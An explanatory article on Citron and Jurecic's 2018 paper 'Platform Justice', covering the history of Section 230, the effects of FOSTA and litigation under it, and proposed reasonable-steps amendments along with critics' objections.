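# "Platform Justice" by Danielle Keats Citron and Quinta Jurecic: Section 230 Reform and Automated Content Moderation

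## The paper, its authors and the law it set out to change

*Platform Justice: Content Moderation at an Inflection Point* is a 2018 paper by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron and the editor Quinta Jurecic on the legal responsibility of online services for what their users post. It concerns Section 230, the 1996 US statute that shields those services from most such liability, and the growing use of software for content moderation, which means deciding which posts to keep and which to remove. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, issued the paper on 5 September as number 1811 in its Aegis series. The series comes from a Hoover working group on national security, technology and law, which the law professor Jack Goldsmith and the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes co-chaired. On 7 September, Citron and Jurecic summarized their argument on Lawfare, a website on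 law and national security that also carries the group's work.

Citron taught at the University of Maryland at the time and later moved to the University of Virginia. By 2018 she had been arguing for changes to Section 230 for ten years. In *How to Fix Section 230* (2023), she recalls first pitching the idea at a privacy law conference in June 2008, where an established scholar asked whether she intended to "jail communists". Her article "Cyber Civil Rights" (2009) proposed making Section 230's protection depend on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Her book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* (2014) made the narrower proposal of excluding the worst sites from that protection. In 2017 she and Wittes returned to the duty of care and drafted statutory language for it. Her 2008 article "Technological Due Process" dealt with automated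 decisions by government agencies, and the Hoover paper adapts its safeguards to private companies.

Jurecic was Lawfare's managing editor and had written editorials for the *Washington Post*. She returned to Section 230 in 2022 in *The politics of Section 230 reform*, a Brookings study of the consequences of FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2018. The act removed part of Section 230's protection from liability in sex trafficking cases and created a new federal crime.

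Citron discloses in an endnote that she sits on the board of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns against the posting of intimate images without consent, and serves unpaid on a Facebook task force on such images. The note accompanies a passage praising Facebook's programme for blocking these images and its cooperation with the same nonprofit, so Citron is not a disinterested observer. Wittes co-chaired the group behind the paper and also co-wrote one of the amendments it discusses.

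### CompuServe, Prodigy and the penalty for moderating

Section 230 grew out of a problem in defamation law. Publishers such as newspapers are liable for libel they print, much as the writer is, while distributors such as bookshops and newsstands are liable only if they knew or had reason to know of it. In the early 1990s, it was unclear whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

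CompuServe, an early commercial online service, carried an electronic newsletter called *Rumorville*. A company named Cubby sued CompuServe over statements in it, alleging libel, business disparagement and unfair competition. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), Judge Leisure of the federal court in New York granted CompuServe summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. An outside contractor managed the forum where the newsletter appeared, and CompuServe had no chance to review an issue before it went up. Leisure likened CompuServe's editorial control to that of "a public library, book store, or newsstand". He therefore treated it as a distributor and held that it was not liable for the statements because it did not know about them.

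Prodigy was a competitor with about two million subscribers, and it sold itself as a family service. In October 1994 an unknown user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of criminal fraud in connection with a share offering, as the Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007) records. The firm sued Prodigy. (The man who ran it, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to defrauding investors and became known as the "Wolf of Wall Street".)

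In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York trial judge (Ain, 1995) held that Prodigy was a publisher, with a publisher's liability even for posts it had never seen. Prodigy argued that nobody could read all of the 60,000 messages its users posted each day. But the judge found that the company had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". It had content guidelines, software that screened every post for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" under contract who enforced the guidelines and could delete messages. It had also publicly compared itself to a newspaper.

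Together, the two rulings favored services that monitored their content less. CompuServe exercised little control over its content and won, while Prodigy screened for profanity and lost over an alleged libel that its filter was not designed to catch. Ain anticipated the objection that services would stop moderating, but argued that customers who wanted a family-oriented service would pay for the control and the legal exposure that came with it. This works only if a service can price the risk, and it is hard to see how Prodigy could have done so with tens of thousands of posts a day and strict liability for each.

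The legal scholar Eric Goldman calls the resulting problem the moderator's dilemma. No service can moderate perfectly. If imperfect moderation raises its legal risk, a service can protect itself by removing far too much, so that nothing unlawful stays up, or by no longer reviewing content, so that nobody can say it knew about unlawful posts.

The Prodigy ruling was a weak precedent. A trial court's decision binds no other court, and Citron notes that none had adopted its approach. The parties settled. Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had injured the plaintiffs' reputation, though its lawyers told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that this was not an apology. But Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, feared that the young industry would moderate less to avoid liability, and they drafted a statute to override the ruling.

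### How the shield works

Their provision, Section 230, became law in February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, alongside a measure that made it a crime to transmit indecent material to minors online. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions as a violation of free speech, but Section 230 survived. Its operative part, under a heading about protection for "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening, has two provisions, numbered (c)(1) and (c)(2) in the U.S. Code section titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*.

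Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also protects those who supply others with filtering tools.

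Suppose a user of a social network falsely posts that a named baker has poisoned customers. The baker can sue the user, but (c)(1) prevents the baker from winning a defamation claim against the network for carrying the post, even if the network knows the accusation is false. If the network deletes the post, (c)(2) protects it against a suit by the user over the removal, provided it acted in good faith. The network can therefore look for bad posts, removing some and missing others, without taking on added liability.

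Section 230 protects services from liability only for other people's content. A service responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a post counts as a content provider itself and can be liable for it. From the start, the statute left federal criminal law, intellectual property law and the federal law on the privacy of electronic communications untouched, but it blocked state criminal charges that conflicted with it.

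Courts have read (c)(1) broadly. The Congressional Research Service, in *Section 230* (2024), traces this to *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 decision in which a federal appeals court barred suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw content. On that reading, (c)(1) protects many decisions to take posts down as well as decisions to leave them up, so (c)(2), which requires good faith, adds less protection than its wording suggests.

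Citron sees the breadth of this reading as the main problem. One of her later examples is Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and sent strangers to his home expecting to act out rape fantasies. About 1,400 men confronted him over ten months, and Grindr answered his complaints with an automated reply. Herrick sued Grindr over the design of the app, which lacked common tools for identifying and blocking abusive users. A trial court and an appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claims.

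Whether Congress meant to protect a service in Grindr's position is disputed, and the statute offers some support for each side. Its heading refers to Good Samaritans, and one of its declared policies is to remove disincentives to filtering. Wyden has since said that the aim was to make companies responsible "in terms of policing their platforms". But the text of (c)(1) does not require a service to moderate at all before it can claim protection, and another declared policy is to keep the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Citron concedes that this protection let search engines link freely and let social networks accept anyone as a user without fear of suits over their posts, but she objects that people whom other users abuse have suffered as a result.

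Courts are still deciding how far Section 230's protection extends. Some have accepted claims about a product's design, as the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, did in a 2021 case against Snap. In August 2026 the same court dismissed early appeals by Meta and TikTok, so thousands of suits over allegedly addictive social media can proceed, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). The court held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A company that loses on Section 230 early in a case may therefore have to keep defending the case before an appeals court will consider the issue. Citron and Jurecic, like most writers on the subject, call the protection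 "immunity" throughout.

### The political setting, 2016 to 2018

For two decades few people outside law and technology had heard of Section 230. That began to change with the 2016 presidential election, when Russian operatives used social media, including Facebook's advertising system, to inflame American political divisions. It is doubtful how much this affected the vote, and Jurecic's Brookings paper cites the political scientist Thomas Rid's argument that the Russian posts did more to shape press coverage of interference than to change votes. But the political effect was large, because harms that scholars and victims had described for years now looked like a threat to national security. In late 2017 Congress questioned Facebook, Twitter and Google about the interference, and Wyden told the companies that they had failed to use the protection his own statute gave them.

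The Hoover paper opens with a memo that Facebook vice president Andrew Bosworth circulated in June 2016. Bosworth wrote that Facebook connects people and that the results might include a life saved or a death: "Maybe someone dies in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools." Days earlier, the company's live video service had broadcast a killing. The following month, the families of five victims of Hamas attacks sued Facebook over the group's use of the platform. BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, when Facebook was already being criticized because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data under false pretences. Citron and Jurecic treat the leak as showing the public that technology companies understood the destructive uses of their services and had chosen not to redesign them. They read a good deal into one executive's memo, but years of documented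 complaints support their wider point that the companies had long had warning.

FOSTA had passed the Senate the week before the leak. On 10 April 2018, the day before it became law, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate, and Senator John Thune told him to regard the bill as "a wake-up call for the tech community". Zuckerberg said that building tools was not enough and that Facebook had to make sure people used them for good, though he did not discuss Section 230 directly. Some weeks earlier, he had told CNN that he was not sure the company shouldn't be regulated. European governments had also threatened penalties for companies that failed to remove hate speech and terrorist material within 24 hours.

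The Lawfare summary, also titled *Platform Justice*, starts with Twitter's permanent ban of Alex Jones on 6 September 2018, the day after the date on the paper. Jones, a broadcaster, had spread the falsehood that the Sandy Hook school shooting was staged, and his followers had harassed the parents of murdered children. Facebook, Apple and YouTube had acted against him a month earlier. Citron and Jurecic (2018) observe that most of the outrage concerned the delay, although a ban across nearly every large platform would have been unthinkable three years earlier. They call Jones's appeal to the First Amendment "facile", since the amendment restrains government and gives nobody a right to post on a private service. But they also think his confusion reflects a real difficulty, which is that a few companies now govern much of public debate and American free-speech law barely addresses private power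 of that kind.

### The argument in outline

Citron and Jurecic argue that Section 230 needs an overhaul. They say that, as courts apply it, services have no legal reason to take down most illegal material, and people harmed by that material have no leverage to make them act. But they think FOSTA is the wrong model because its wording is too broad and its subject too narrow. They sketch other amendments that would tie immunity more closely to a service's conduct.

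The second half of the paper examines what companies do under threat of regulation, before any new law compels them. Many were handing moderation to software, which works well for some kinds of material and makes serious mistakes with others. Citron and Jurecic ask, but do not settle, whether the kind of amendment they favour would itself push companies to automate more and so remove more lawful speech. They advise both legislators and companies to move carefully.

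Citron and Jurecic stress that their proposals are tentative. Their aim is "far more modest" than a definitive legislative response, and they offer their alternatives to FOSTA as "possibilities, rather than fully realized recommendations", to start a conversation about reform. A critic who attacks the amendments as unfinished therefore repeats what they concede. They are certain, though, that the Section 230 shield will change, and write that the pressing question is "not whether the safe harbor will be altered, but to what extent".

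*Platform Justice* is also imprecise about earlier changes to Section 230. Hoover's abstract calls FOSTA the "first-ever statutory amendment" to the law, and the body of the paper calls it the first "statutory exception". Jurecic corrects this in a footnote to her Brookings paper, which notes that Congress amended the statute in 1998 to make providers tell customers that parental controls were available. FOSTA was the first amendment to take protection away, but it was not the first exception, since the original 1996 text already contained several.

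## Why the authors rejected FOSTA, and what the law did

FOSTA grew out of failed lawsuits over online classified advertising. Since 2003, federal law had allowed survivors of sex trafficking to sue those responsible. But when survivors sued the publishers of ads that had allegedly helped their traffickers, courts held that Section 230 barred the claims. Citron and Jurecic say Backpage, then the largest online platform for buying and selling sex, inspired the act.

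FOSTA covers two kinds of conduct that federal law otherwise treats separately. Sex trafficking means using force, fraud or coercion to make adults sell sex, or causing children to sell sex by any means. Prostitution is any sale of sex, including by adults who choose the work. It is illegal in every state except Nevada, where some counties permit it, but it is not in itself a federal crime.

### What the act changed

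As passed, the *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018) first creates a new federal crime, 18 U.S.C. 2421A. Anyone who owns, manages or operates an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person" faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to 25 years if the defendant promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Anyone injured by either aggravated form of the offence can sue for damages. Federal prosecutors needed no exception to Section 230 to bring charges, since Section 230 never blocked federal criminal law.

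The act also widens the existing crime of sex trafficking in section 1591. That section already punished people who knowingly benefit from "participation in a venture" that engages in trafficking, but did not define participation. FOSTA defines it as "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" a trafficking offence. Citron and Jurecic describe this as a change about advertising, though the enacted definition covers help with any form of trafficking.

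Then come the exceptions to Section 230, in a new paragraph, (e)(5). It lets three kinds of case go ahead:

- civil suits that trafficking victims bring under section 1595, if the conduct behind the claim violates section 1591;
- state criminal charges for conduct that would violate section 1591;
- state criminal charges for conduct that would violate section 2421A, if promoting prostitution is illegal in the place the defendant targeted.

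These exceptions apply to conduct from before the act. They leave intact the (c)(2) protection for removing content in good faith. A service's risk therefore comes from the ads it misses, because its moderation might help prove that it knew what was on the site.

Finally, FOSTA lets state attorneys general bring civil suits in federal court, on behalf of their residents, against anyone who violates section 1591.

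Most of the public argument concerned the exceptions to immunity. But Albert, Brundige and Lee, in the *Columbia Human Rights Law Review*, find that the exceptions, read strictly, changed immunity relatively little in most circumstances. They see more danger in the new criminal provisions, which they think could criminalize a great deal of speech and advocacy.

### Two objections

Citron and Jurecic objected first to the wording. They found the phrase "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" confusing and blamed the number of congressional offices that helped draft the bill. A company that could not tell what counted as knowing facilitation would face the moderator's dilemma again. They thought such a company was more likely to remove too much than to stop moderating, because refusing to moderate sex ads would look bad. They also expected the wording to discourage state and local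 prosecutors, who would not want to spend scarce resources on cases that might confuse juries or fail on vagueness grounds.

Citron and Jurecic's second objection, which they call "more troubling", is that FOSTA deals with only one subject and leaves everything else under the old rule, including stalking by online mobs, the use of platforms by designated terrorist organizations and violations of election law. They concede that a narrow exception lets Congress see whether the approach works before extending it. But they doubt that a gridlocked Congress would ever add another, and they think the record of existing narrow exceptions is poor.

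Clearer wording would answer the first objection but not the second, while a broader law could spread the over-removal Citron and Jurecic feared to many more subjects.

### The closures

Online services began reacting before FOSTA became law. Two days after the Senate passed the bill on 21 March 2018, the classified-ad site Craigslist closed its entire personals section, including the non-sexual categories. It said it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". Around the same time, the discussion site Reddit banned users from arranging paid sexual contact. COYOTE RI, a sex workers' group, was already listing websites that had shut down or dropped their American ads.

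In April, Cloudflare stopped serving Switter, a social network that the Australian collective Assembly Four had built for sex workers. Cloudflare delivers other companies' web pages and protects them from attack, and it neither ran Switter nor wrote its rules. Its general counsel called FOSTA a "bad law" but said the company had to comply, adding, "We're trying to figure out how law enforcement is going to apply it." This is the paper's best evidence that FOSTA was vague, since Cloudflare cut off a whole network without knowing whether the law applied to Cloudflare. Switter found another provider and was back after about seven hours. In early 2022, Assembly Four announced that Switter would close, which Jurecic connected with newer legislation, including Britain's Online Safety Bill.

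The evidence about Reddit is weaker. Neither Reddit nor the adult-advertising sites that shut down gave FOSTA as a reason, and Citron and Jurecic infer the connection from the timing.

A lawsuit against FOSTA later added examples from outside the sex trade. *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (Millett, 2023) describes a massage therapist, Eric Koszyk, who lost his advertising when Craigslist removed its "therapeutic services" section. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which advocates for the health and safety of sex workers, said that it had censored its own publications. Another group dropped plans for a tool for sex workers to report violent behaviour. The plaintiffs had an interest in showing harm, but an appeals court accepted in 2020 that Koszyk's loss was traceable to FOSTA, so Citron and Jurecic were right about over-removal.

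### Backpage and the market after April 2018

Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed FOSTA. The seizure makes it harder to tell what the act itself did, but *Platform Justice*, published five months later, does not mention it.

*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concludes that nobody can trace the later changes in the market to one event or the other. The cause is clearer for some companies. Craigslist and Reddit acted before the seizure, and Craigslist and Cloudflare both named FOSTA as the reason for their decisions.

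That trade continued online. GAO found that many operators moved their sites abroad, mainly to Europe, and that buyers and sellers scattered across competing platforms, none of which dominated nationally. More buyers turned to "hobby boards", where customers review sex workers, and to "sugar dating" sites, which present paid arrangements as relationships. Defendants found buyers mainly through the internet in 390 of the 466 federal trafficking cases that were active in 2019 and for which the method was public. Those figures cover only prosecutions, so they cannot show whether trafficking itself rose or fell.

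Investigations became harder because foreign operators may ignore American legal requests, formal requests through other governments can take months or years, and the newer platforms use complicated payment systems. Jurecic suggests in her Brookings paper that FOSTA may have hindered the pursuit of traffickers in this way. GAO's evidence only partly supports this. The FBI reported in a 2019 document that its ability to find victims and perpetrators fell significantly after Backpage was taken down, and FBI officials explained that agents had known the site well and that it had generally answered their requests. That loss would have followed the seizure even if Congress had never passed FOSTA. Platforms may have moved abroad in response to either the seizure or the law.

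The same difficulty affects the research on sex workers. At a March 2022 panel, published as Brookings' *The Future of Section 230 Reform*, Jurecic cited a study by the collective Hacking//Hustling in which sex workers reported more violence and less economic security after FOSTA. News reports from the first months after the law described more sex workers looking for clients on the street, where they could not screen clients in advance. Even in New Zealand, which has decriminalized sex work, workers lost websites they had relied on.

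Advocacy groups, which mostly reach people already in contact with them, did much of this research. No complete list of sex workers exists from which to draw a random sample. Respondents had also lost Backpage and several other sites within a few weeks. The findings are therefore better evidence that losing online advertising hurt sex workers than of how much of the harm FOSTA alone caused. Representative Ro Khanna and Senator Elizabeth Warren have proposed a federal study of the question, which Jurecic thinks Congress should have done before legislating.

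### Few prosecutions

By March 2021 federal prosecutors had used section 2421A twice. In the first case, against a defendant named Palms in 2019, the judge acquitted on that count without sending it to the jury. In the second, prosecutors charged Wilhan Martono, the owner of CityXGuide, with the aggravated offence in June 2020. The trial court had rejected Martono's argument that the act was vague and overbroad, but the case was still pending when GAO reported.

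This is consistent with the paper's forecast but doesn't confirm it, because Citron and Jurecic had written about state and local prosecutors, whom GAO did not count. Justice Department officials told GAO that the act was new, that it could punish only conduct after its passage, and that prosecutors already had charges that worked. They did not give the paper's reason, that the act's wording would deter prosecutors. From 2014 through 2020 the department brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such platforms, mostly under racketeering and money laundering laws. Three of them concerned Backpage, and prosecutors did not use FOSTA to charge its operators.

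Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director responsible for the report, told the online magazine Filter that it "may be premature" to call the act useless to law enforcement after three years. Goodwin agreed in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that the act had not led to a wave of federal prosecutions, but pointed to its maximum sentence of 25 years, compared with the five to 20 years that the older charges typically carry.

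### What the courts made of the wording

The Woodhull foundation and four other plaintiffs challenged FOSTA in June 2018. In an endnote to *Platform Justice*, Citron and Jurecic express sympathy with the plaintiffs' argument that the law is vague. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the act in July 2023.

Millett, writing for the court, accepts that "facilitate" can mean merely making something easier, which might cover a website with safety advice. But she reads the word in context. "Facilitating" appears beside "assisting" and "supporting" in a criminal statute, so she takes it to mean aiding and abetting, or deliberately helping someone else commit a crime. She reads "promote or facilitate" in section 2421A the same way, noting that the act requires an intent to promote the prostitution "of another person", not prostitution in general. On this reading, the crime does not cover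 arguing for legalization, giving sex workers general advice on avoiding abuse, or archiving old web pages. The First Amendment does not protect speech that aids and abets a crime, so the challenge failed.

The ruling addresses much of what Albert, Brundige and Lee feared, at least where courts follow it. It weakens Citron and Jurecic's objection less than it may seem to. They objected that companies could not tell what the act required and would overreact, but a statute is unconstitutionally vague only if courts can find no standard in it using the ordinary tools of interpretation. In 2020 the same appeals court had described two possible readings of "facilitate", and the narrow one did not prevail until five years after Craigslist closed its personals.

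Civil suits produced a separate dispute over what a company must know to be liable. Section 1595 allows victims to sue those who "should have known" about trafficking, but FOSTA's exception applies only if the conduct also violates section 1591, which requires actual knowledge. Early rulings split on which standard governed. In *Another Problematic FOSTA Ruling*, Goldman (2022) wrote, "Courts cannot figure out how to interpret FOSTA," and added that judges were bending the law to favour victims.

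Later that year the Ninth Circuit chose the stricter standard in a suit against Reddit over sexual images of children that its users had posted. Plaintiffs must plausibly allege that the website's own conduct, rather than its users' conduct, violated section 1591, as Goldman explains in *Defendants Get Important FOSTA Win in 9th Circuit*. In May 2023 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines case regarding Reddit’s liability for hosting child pornography* (2023). The standard gives companies less reason to remove lawful material out of fear of liability, but it also gives them a reason not to look for illegal material, which is the other half of the moderator's dilemma.

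### Too broad or too weak?

Victims have gained little from the exception. Citron said at the Brookings panel that a research assistant had found 35 civil suits, most of which had stalled or been dismissed because the platform lacked specific knowledge of the trafficking. GAO looked only for suits under the new section 2421A and found one, a $26 million claim that a court dismissed in March 2021.

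The plaintiffs in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025, met the same obstacle. They had sued Twitter, now X, over sexual images of them as minors. The court held that FOSTA's exception did not apply because the two plaintiffs had not alleged that Twitter itself violated section 1591. It did revive two other claims, one for negligence and one over the defective design of Twitter's system for reporting such material. Those claims would have survived without FOSTA because, in the court's words as quoted in Goldman's *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, they "do not arise from Twitter's role as a publisher".

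The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns for such plaintiffs, called the result a "historic victory" in its *9th Circuit Court Rules X (Twitter) Does Not Have Full Section 230* (2025). The plaintiffs wanted more and asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Their *Reply Brief* (2026) argues that Twitter knew it possessed the images and chose to distribute them anyway, and that Congress expressly lets victims of such crimes sue. Anyone who thinks FOSTA is too weak can point to this record, because Congress passed the law to let victims sue and it has mostly failed to do so.

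The record also supports the paper's second objection. The plaintiffs in the Reddit and Twitter cases complained about the circulation of child sexual abuse images. Because FOSTA's exception covers only trafficking, they had to present that injury as a trafficking claim, and they lost because it did not fit one.

### The authors look back

Citron told the 2022 panel that she and Jurecic had "predicted disaster" in *Platform Justice*. The paper is milder. It calls FOSTA "deeply flawed" but says a better-drafted version "could have been a significant, if modest, step", and it notes that the market for sex work had "not totally collapsed". It mentions the danger of pushing women onto the street in one sentence, as a concern raised by sex workers and some advocates for trafficking victims. By September 2018, the closures at Craigslist and the outage at Switter were months old, so Citron and Jurecic's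 discussion of over-removal largely described what had already happened.

Citron said that the expansion of liability was "more of a perception than reality", and that the threat of suits and charges silenced people even though few succeeded. She had worked on the bill for Senator Kamala Harris, urging something close to an aiding-and-abetting standard, and recalled that each draft came back broader and messier. The court in *Woodhull* eventually read the act much as Citron had wanted Congress to write it, but by then companies had long since decided how to respond to it.

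Kate D'Adamo, an organizer and advocate for sex workers on the same panel, thought the discussion started in the wrong place. People whose work is a crime can rarely turn to the police or the courts, so a right to sue does little for them. A company worried about liability will also treat them as a risk and remove them. D'Adamo said this had happened repeatedly since state attorneys general pressed Craigslist over its adult section in 2010. D'Adamo did not defend the current Section 230 and wanted platforms to answer to their users, but objected to any system in which a platform's first question is "how can I keep my litigation costs low". D'Adamo also wanted government to pay for preventing violence before it appears online. The objection applies to the amendments that Citron and Jurecic prefer as well as to FOSTA, since both work through the threat of liability. D'Adamo did not say what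 else would make an unwilling company act.

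## Three ways to amend Section 230

Citron and Jurecic sketch three amendments that would keep Section 230 but change which services it protects. A service that lost this protection would have to defend itself under ordinary law, but it would be liable for a user's post only if the plaintiff proved defamation, invasion of privacy or some other wrong. Two of the amendments would exclude bad actors, and the third would set a condition for every service.

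### Excluding bad actors

The narrowest proposal comes from Geoffrey Stone, a free speech scholar at the University of Chicago, who suggested it in an April 2018 email to Citron. Stone would deny Section 230 immunity to services that "knowingly and intentionally leave up unambiguously unlawful content" when that content clearly causes serious harm to others. A plaintiff would have to show that the service knew about the content and chose to keep it up, and that the content was unmistakably illegal.

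This would not help every victim. If a user falsely accused a baker of poisoning customers, the network would learn from the baker's complaint that the baker denies the accusation, but would not have proof that it is false. The network could leave the post up and keep its protection, at least until a court ruled on the accusation. A cautious company would therefore act on reports of plainly illegal material, stay out of most disputes about reputation, and have little reason to filter lawful speech.

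But because Stone's rule depends on actual knowledge, a company could also protect itself by reading fewer complaints, which is one half of the moderator's dilemma. Citron and Jurecic do not say whether deliberately ignoring complaints would count as knowledge. They also do not say whether an offending service would lose its immunity for one post or for the whole site.

Citron and Jurecic's variant would exclude services that intentionally solicit or induce unlawful content from Section 230's protection. It borrows from trademark law, which holds a company liable if it induces others to infringe, and they cite law professor Stacey Dogan's work on applying those rules online. The plaintiff would have to prove what the service invited from its slogans, submission forms and content categories. A cautious company could change those without changing its moderation, so Citron and Jurecic expect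 the rule to give "broad breathing space for protected expression".

*The Internet Will Not Break* (Citron and Wittes, 2017) explains that a site now loses immunity if it "materially contributes" to unlawful content, for instance by paying for it or requiring users to post it, but not if it merely encourages it. The gossip site The Dirty asked readers to email "dirt" on people they knew, and its founder, Nik Richie, chose which messages to publish. Courts dismissed suits against Richie over defamatory posts. The solicitation rule might cover such a site, but Richie could argue that he had asked for gossip, which is often lawful. A court would have to decide how specifically a site must ask for unlawful content before it loses immunity.

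Matthew Herrick's suit against Grindr might not fit either exclusion. Grindr never invited anyone to impersonate Herrick, so the solicitation rule would not apply. Under Stone's rule, Herrick could cite more than 100 complaints, but Grindr might reply that an automated system had answered them and that no employee knew what was in them.

### The reasonable-steps condition

Citron and Wittes would instead limit (c)(1) to services whose overall response to unlawful uses is reasonable. *Platform Justice* adopts their wording, which adds two passages to the enacted text.

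| Part of (c)(1) | Enacted text | Proposed text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the shield | "No provider or user of an interactive computer service" | Same |
| Condition | None | "that takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services" |
| Protection | "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" | Same |
| Material | "any information provided by another information content provider" | Same |
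| Lawsuits covered | No limit stated | "any action arising out of the publication of content" from that other provider |

The condition puts the burden on the service to show that its practices as a whole are reasonable. Missing or removing a single post would not decide whether it gets immunity. "Unlawful uses" covers violations of both civil and criminal law. The words "or address", which a draft of the 2017 article lacked, let a service qualify by responding properly after a problem occurs.

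What counts as reasonable would vary by service. Citron and Jurecic accept that a network with millions of posts a day cannot answer every complaint within a day or two. But they think it may be able to use software that recognizes material already found unlawful, and they expect the duty to grow as such tools improve.

The added words about lawsuits narrow the shield in a different way. *Platform Justice* does not explain them, but Citron and Wittes argue that courts should apply (c)(1) only to claims about publishing users' content. Their example is *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), in which two men used a networking site for models to lure a woman to a false audition, where they drugged and raped her. She sued the site's owner, alleging that it knew about the men and never warned users. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because it was about the missing warning and would not have required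 the site to edit or remove anything. The amendment would write that distinction into the statute, so a company that took every reasonable step against unlawful posts could still be sued for failing to warn users.

Citron and Wittes think Twitter would probably pass the test for terrorist content, since it removed more than 377,000 pro-terrorism accounts in the first half of 2017. They doubt that Omegle would pass, because it paired strangers for private chats and told visitors on its front page that sexual predators had been known to use the site. A cautious company under this rule would publish clear policies, staff a complaints process and keep records of both, because it might have to prove to a jury that they were adequate.

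### What Cloudflare would owe Switter

Citron and Jurecic apply the standard to Cloudflare, which had cut off the sex workers' network Switter after FOSTA. Under the reasonable-steps condition, they write, Cloudflare could serve Switter without risking liability for every post, provided that "on the main" it took reasonable steps against unlawful activity there. If Cloudflare knew of something illegal, it might have to notify Switter but would not necessarily have to withdraw its service.

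This suits a company like Cloudflare, which does not run its clients' sites and can do little about a single post except pass on a warning or disconnect the whole site. If passing on the warning is enough to satisfy the rule, the company faces much less pressure to disconnect the site.

But Citron and Jurecic do not say what Cloudflare would have to do in this example if Switter ignored the warning, which was a real possibility for an Australian network. They also do not say whether Cloudflare would have to look for illegal posts or only report the ones it learned about. And the amended (c)(1) would not have protected Cloudflare from prosecution for the federal crime that FOSTA created.

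### The case against a reasonableness test

Critics have mostly argued with the 2017 article, and *Platform Justice* rarely comes up in the debate. In *Reasonableness as Censorship* (2021), the law professor Enrique Armijo quotes the 2017 article's statutory language. His early footnote on the reformers' case lists four articles that Citron co-wrote but omits *Platform Justice*, although he cites a later paper from the same Hoover series. Citron cites *Platform Justice* in 2023 as a source for the duty to stop abuse from recurring.

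Armijo's main practical objection is that juries would hold smaller companies to a standard set by the largest, which the smaller ones could not afford to meet. Negligence law compares a defendant with others in its industry. That works for carmakers, which resemble one another, but Facebook, Wikipedia, Dropbox and a newspaper's comment section have little in common. Facebook's own position lends Armijo's prediction some support. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg asked Congress to require platforms to show that they had systems for finding and removing unlawful content, which Facebook already had. Juries also tend to think that harm was foreseeable once it has happened.

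Citron calls the worry about startups "a fair point" but replies that small sites can do great damage. Anon-IB, a site for intimate images that probably has few employees, has tormented thousands of women and girls. At the Brookings panel in 2022, Wittes asked why a broad rule would misfire less than the narrow FOSTA had. Citron answered that what is reasonable depends on a company's size. That answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about uncertainty, since a startup still cannot know what a jury will expect of a company its size. Armijo says "proportionality", the word Zuckerberg used, is ambiguous and will invite litigation.

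Armijo also argues that negligence law generally holds people liable for risks they create, and seldom for failing to stop someone else. In *Scott v. Hull* (1970), an Ohio court held that the owners of a building were not liable for defamatory graffiti on its wall, even after the plaintiff had told them about it. In 1952, a California court ruled against tavern owners who did not remove a defamatory message from a bathroom wall. Armijo explains the difference by noting that the tavern kept admitting customers who could read the message. But a social network also keeps inviting people to read what its users post, so the tavern may be the closer comparison.

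Citron and Wittes point out that courts have held landlords, shopping malls, hospitals and banks liable for enabling crimes they could have foreseen. Armijo answers that a property owner owes a duty only to people likely to be on the property, while a social network would owe one to anybody its users might mention.

Armijo argues that the First Amendment protects a service's moderation decisions as speech, and that it lets the government punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker intends imminent lawless action and is likely to cause it. Citron and Wittes reply that the Constitution does not require Section 230. The *Washington Post* has no blanket immunity from suits over its articles, and a service without Section 230 immunity could still raise every constitutional defence. On that view, the rule about advocacy would defeat many suits over extremist posts but few over stalking or intimate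 images.

Armijo's claim about moderation is harder to answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated choosing and arranging users' posts for a feed as expressive activity. Courts have not settled whether Congress may deny a service a legal benefit because of how it makes those choices.

Goldman objects on procedural grounds. A judge can now dismiss most claims over users' posts at the start of a case, before either side spends much money. Goldman considers this a large part of Section 230's value, and he wrote in 2019 that it means startups don't have to raise extra money before launch to fight "business-crippling lawsuits".

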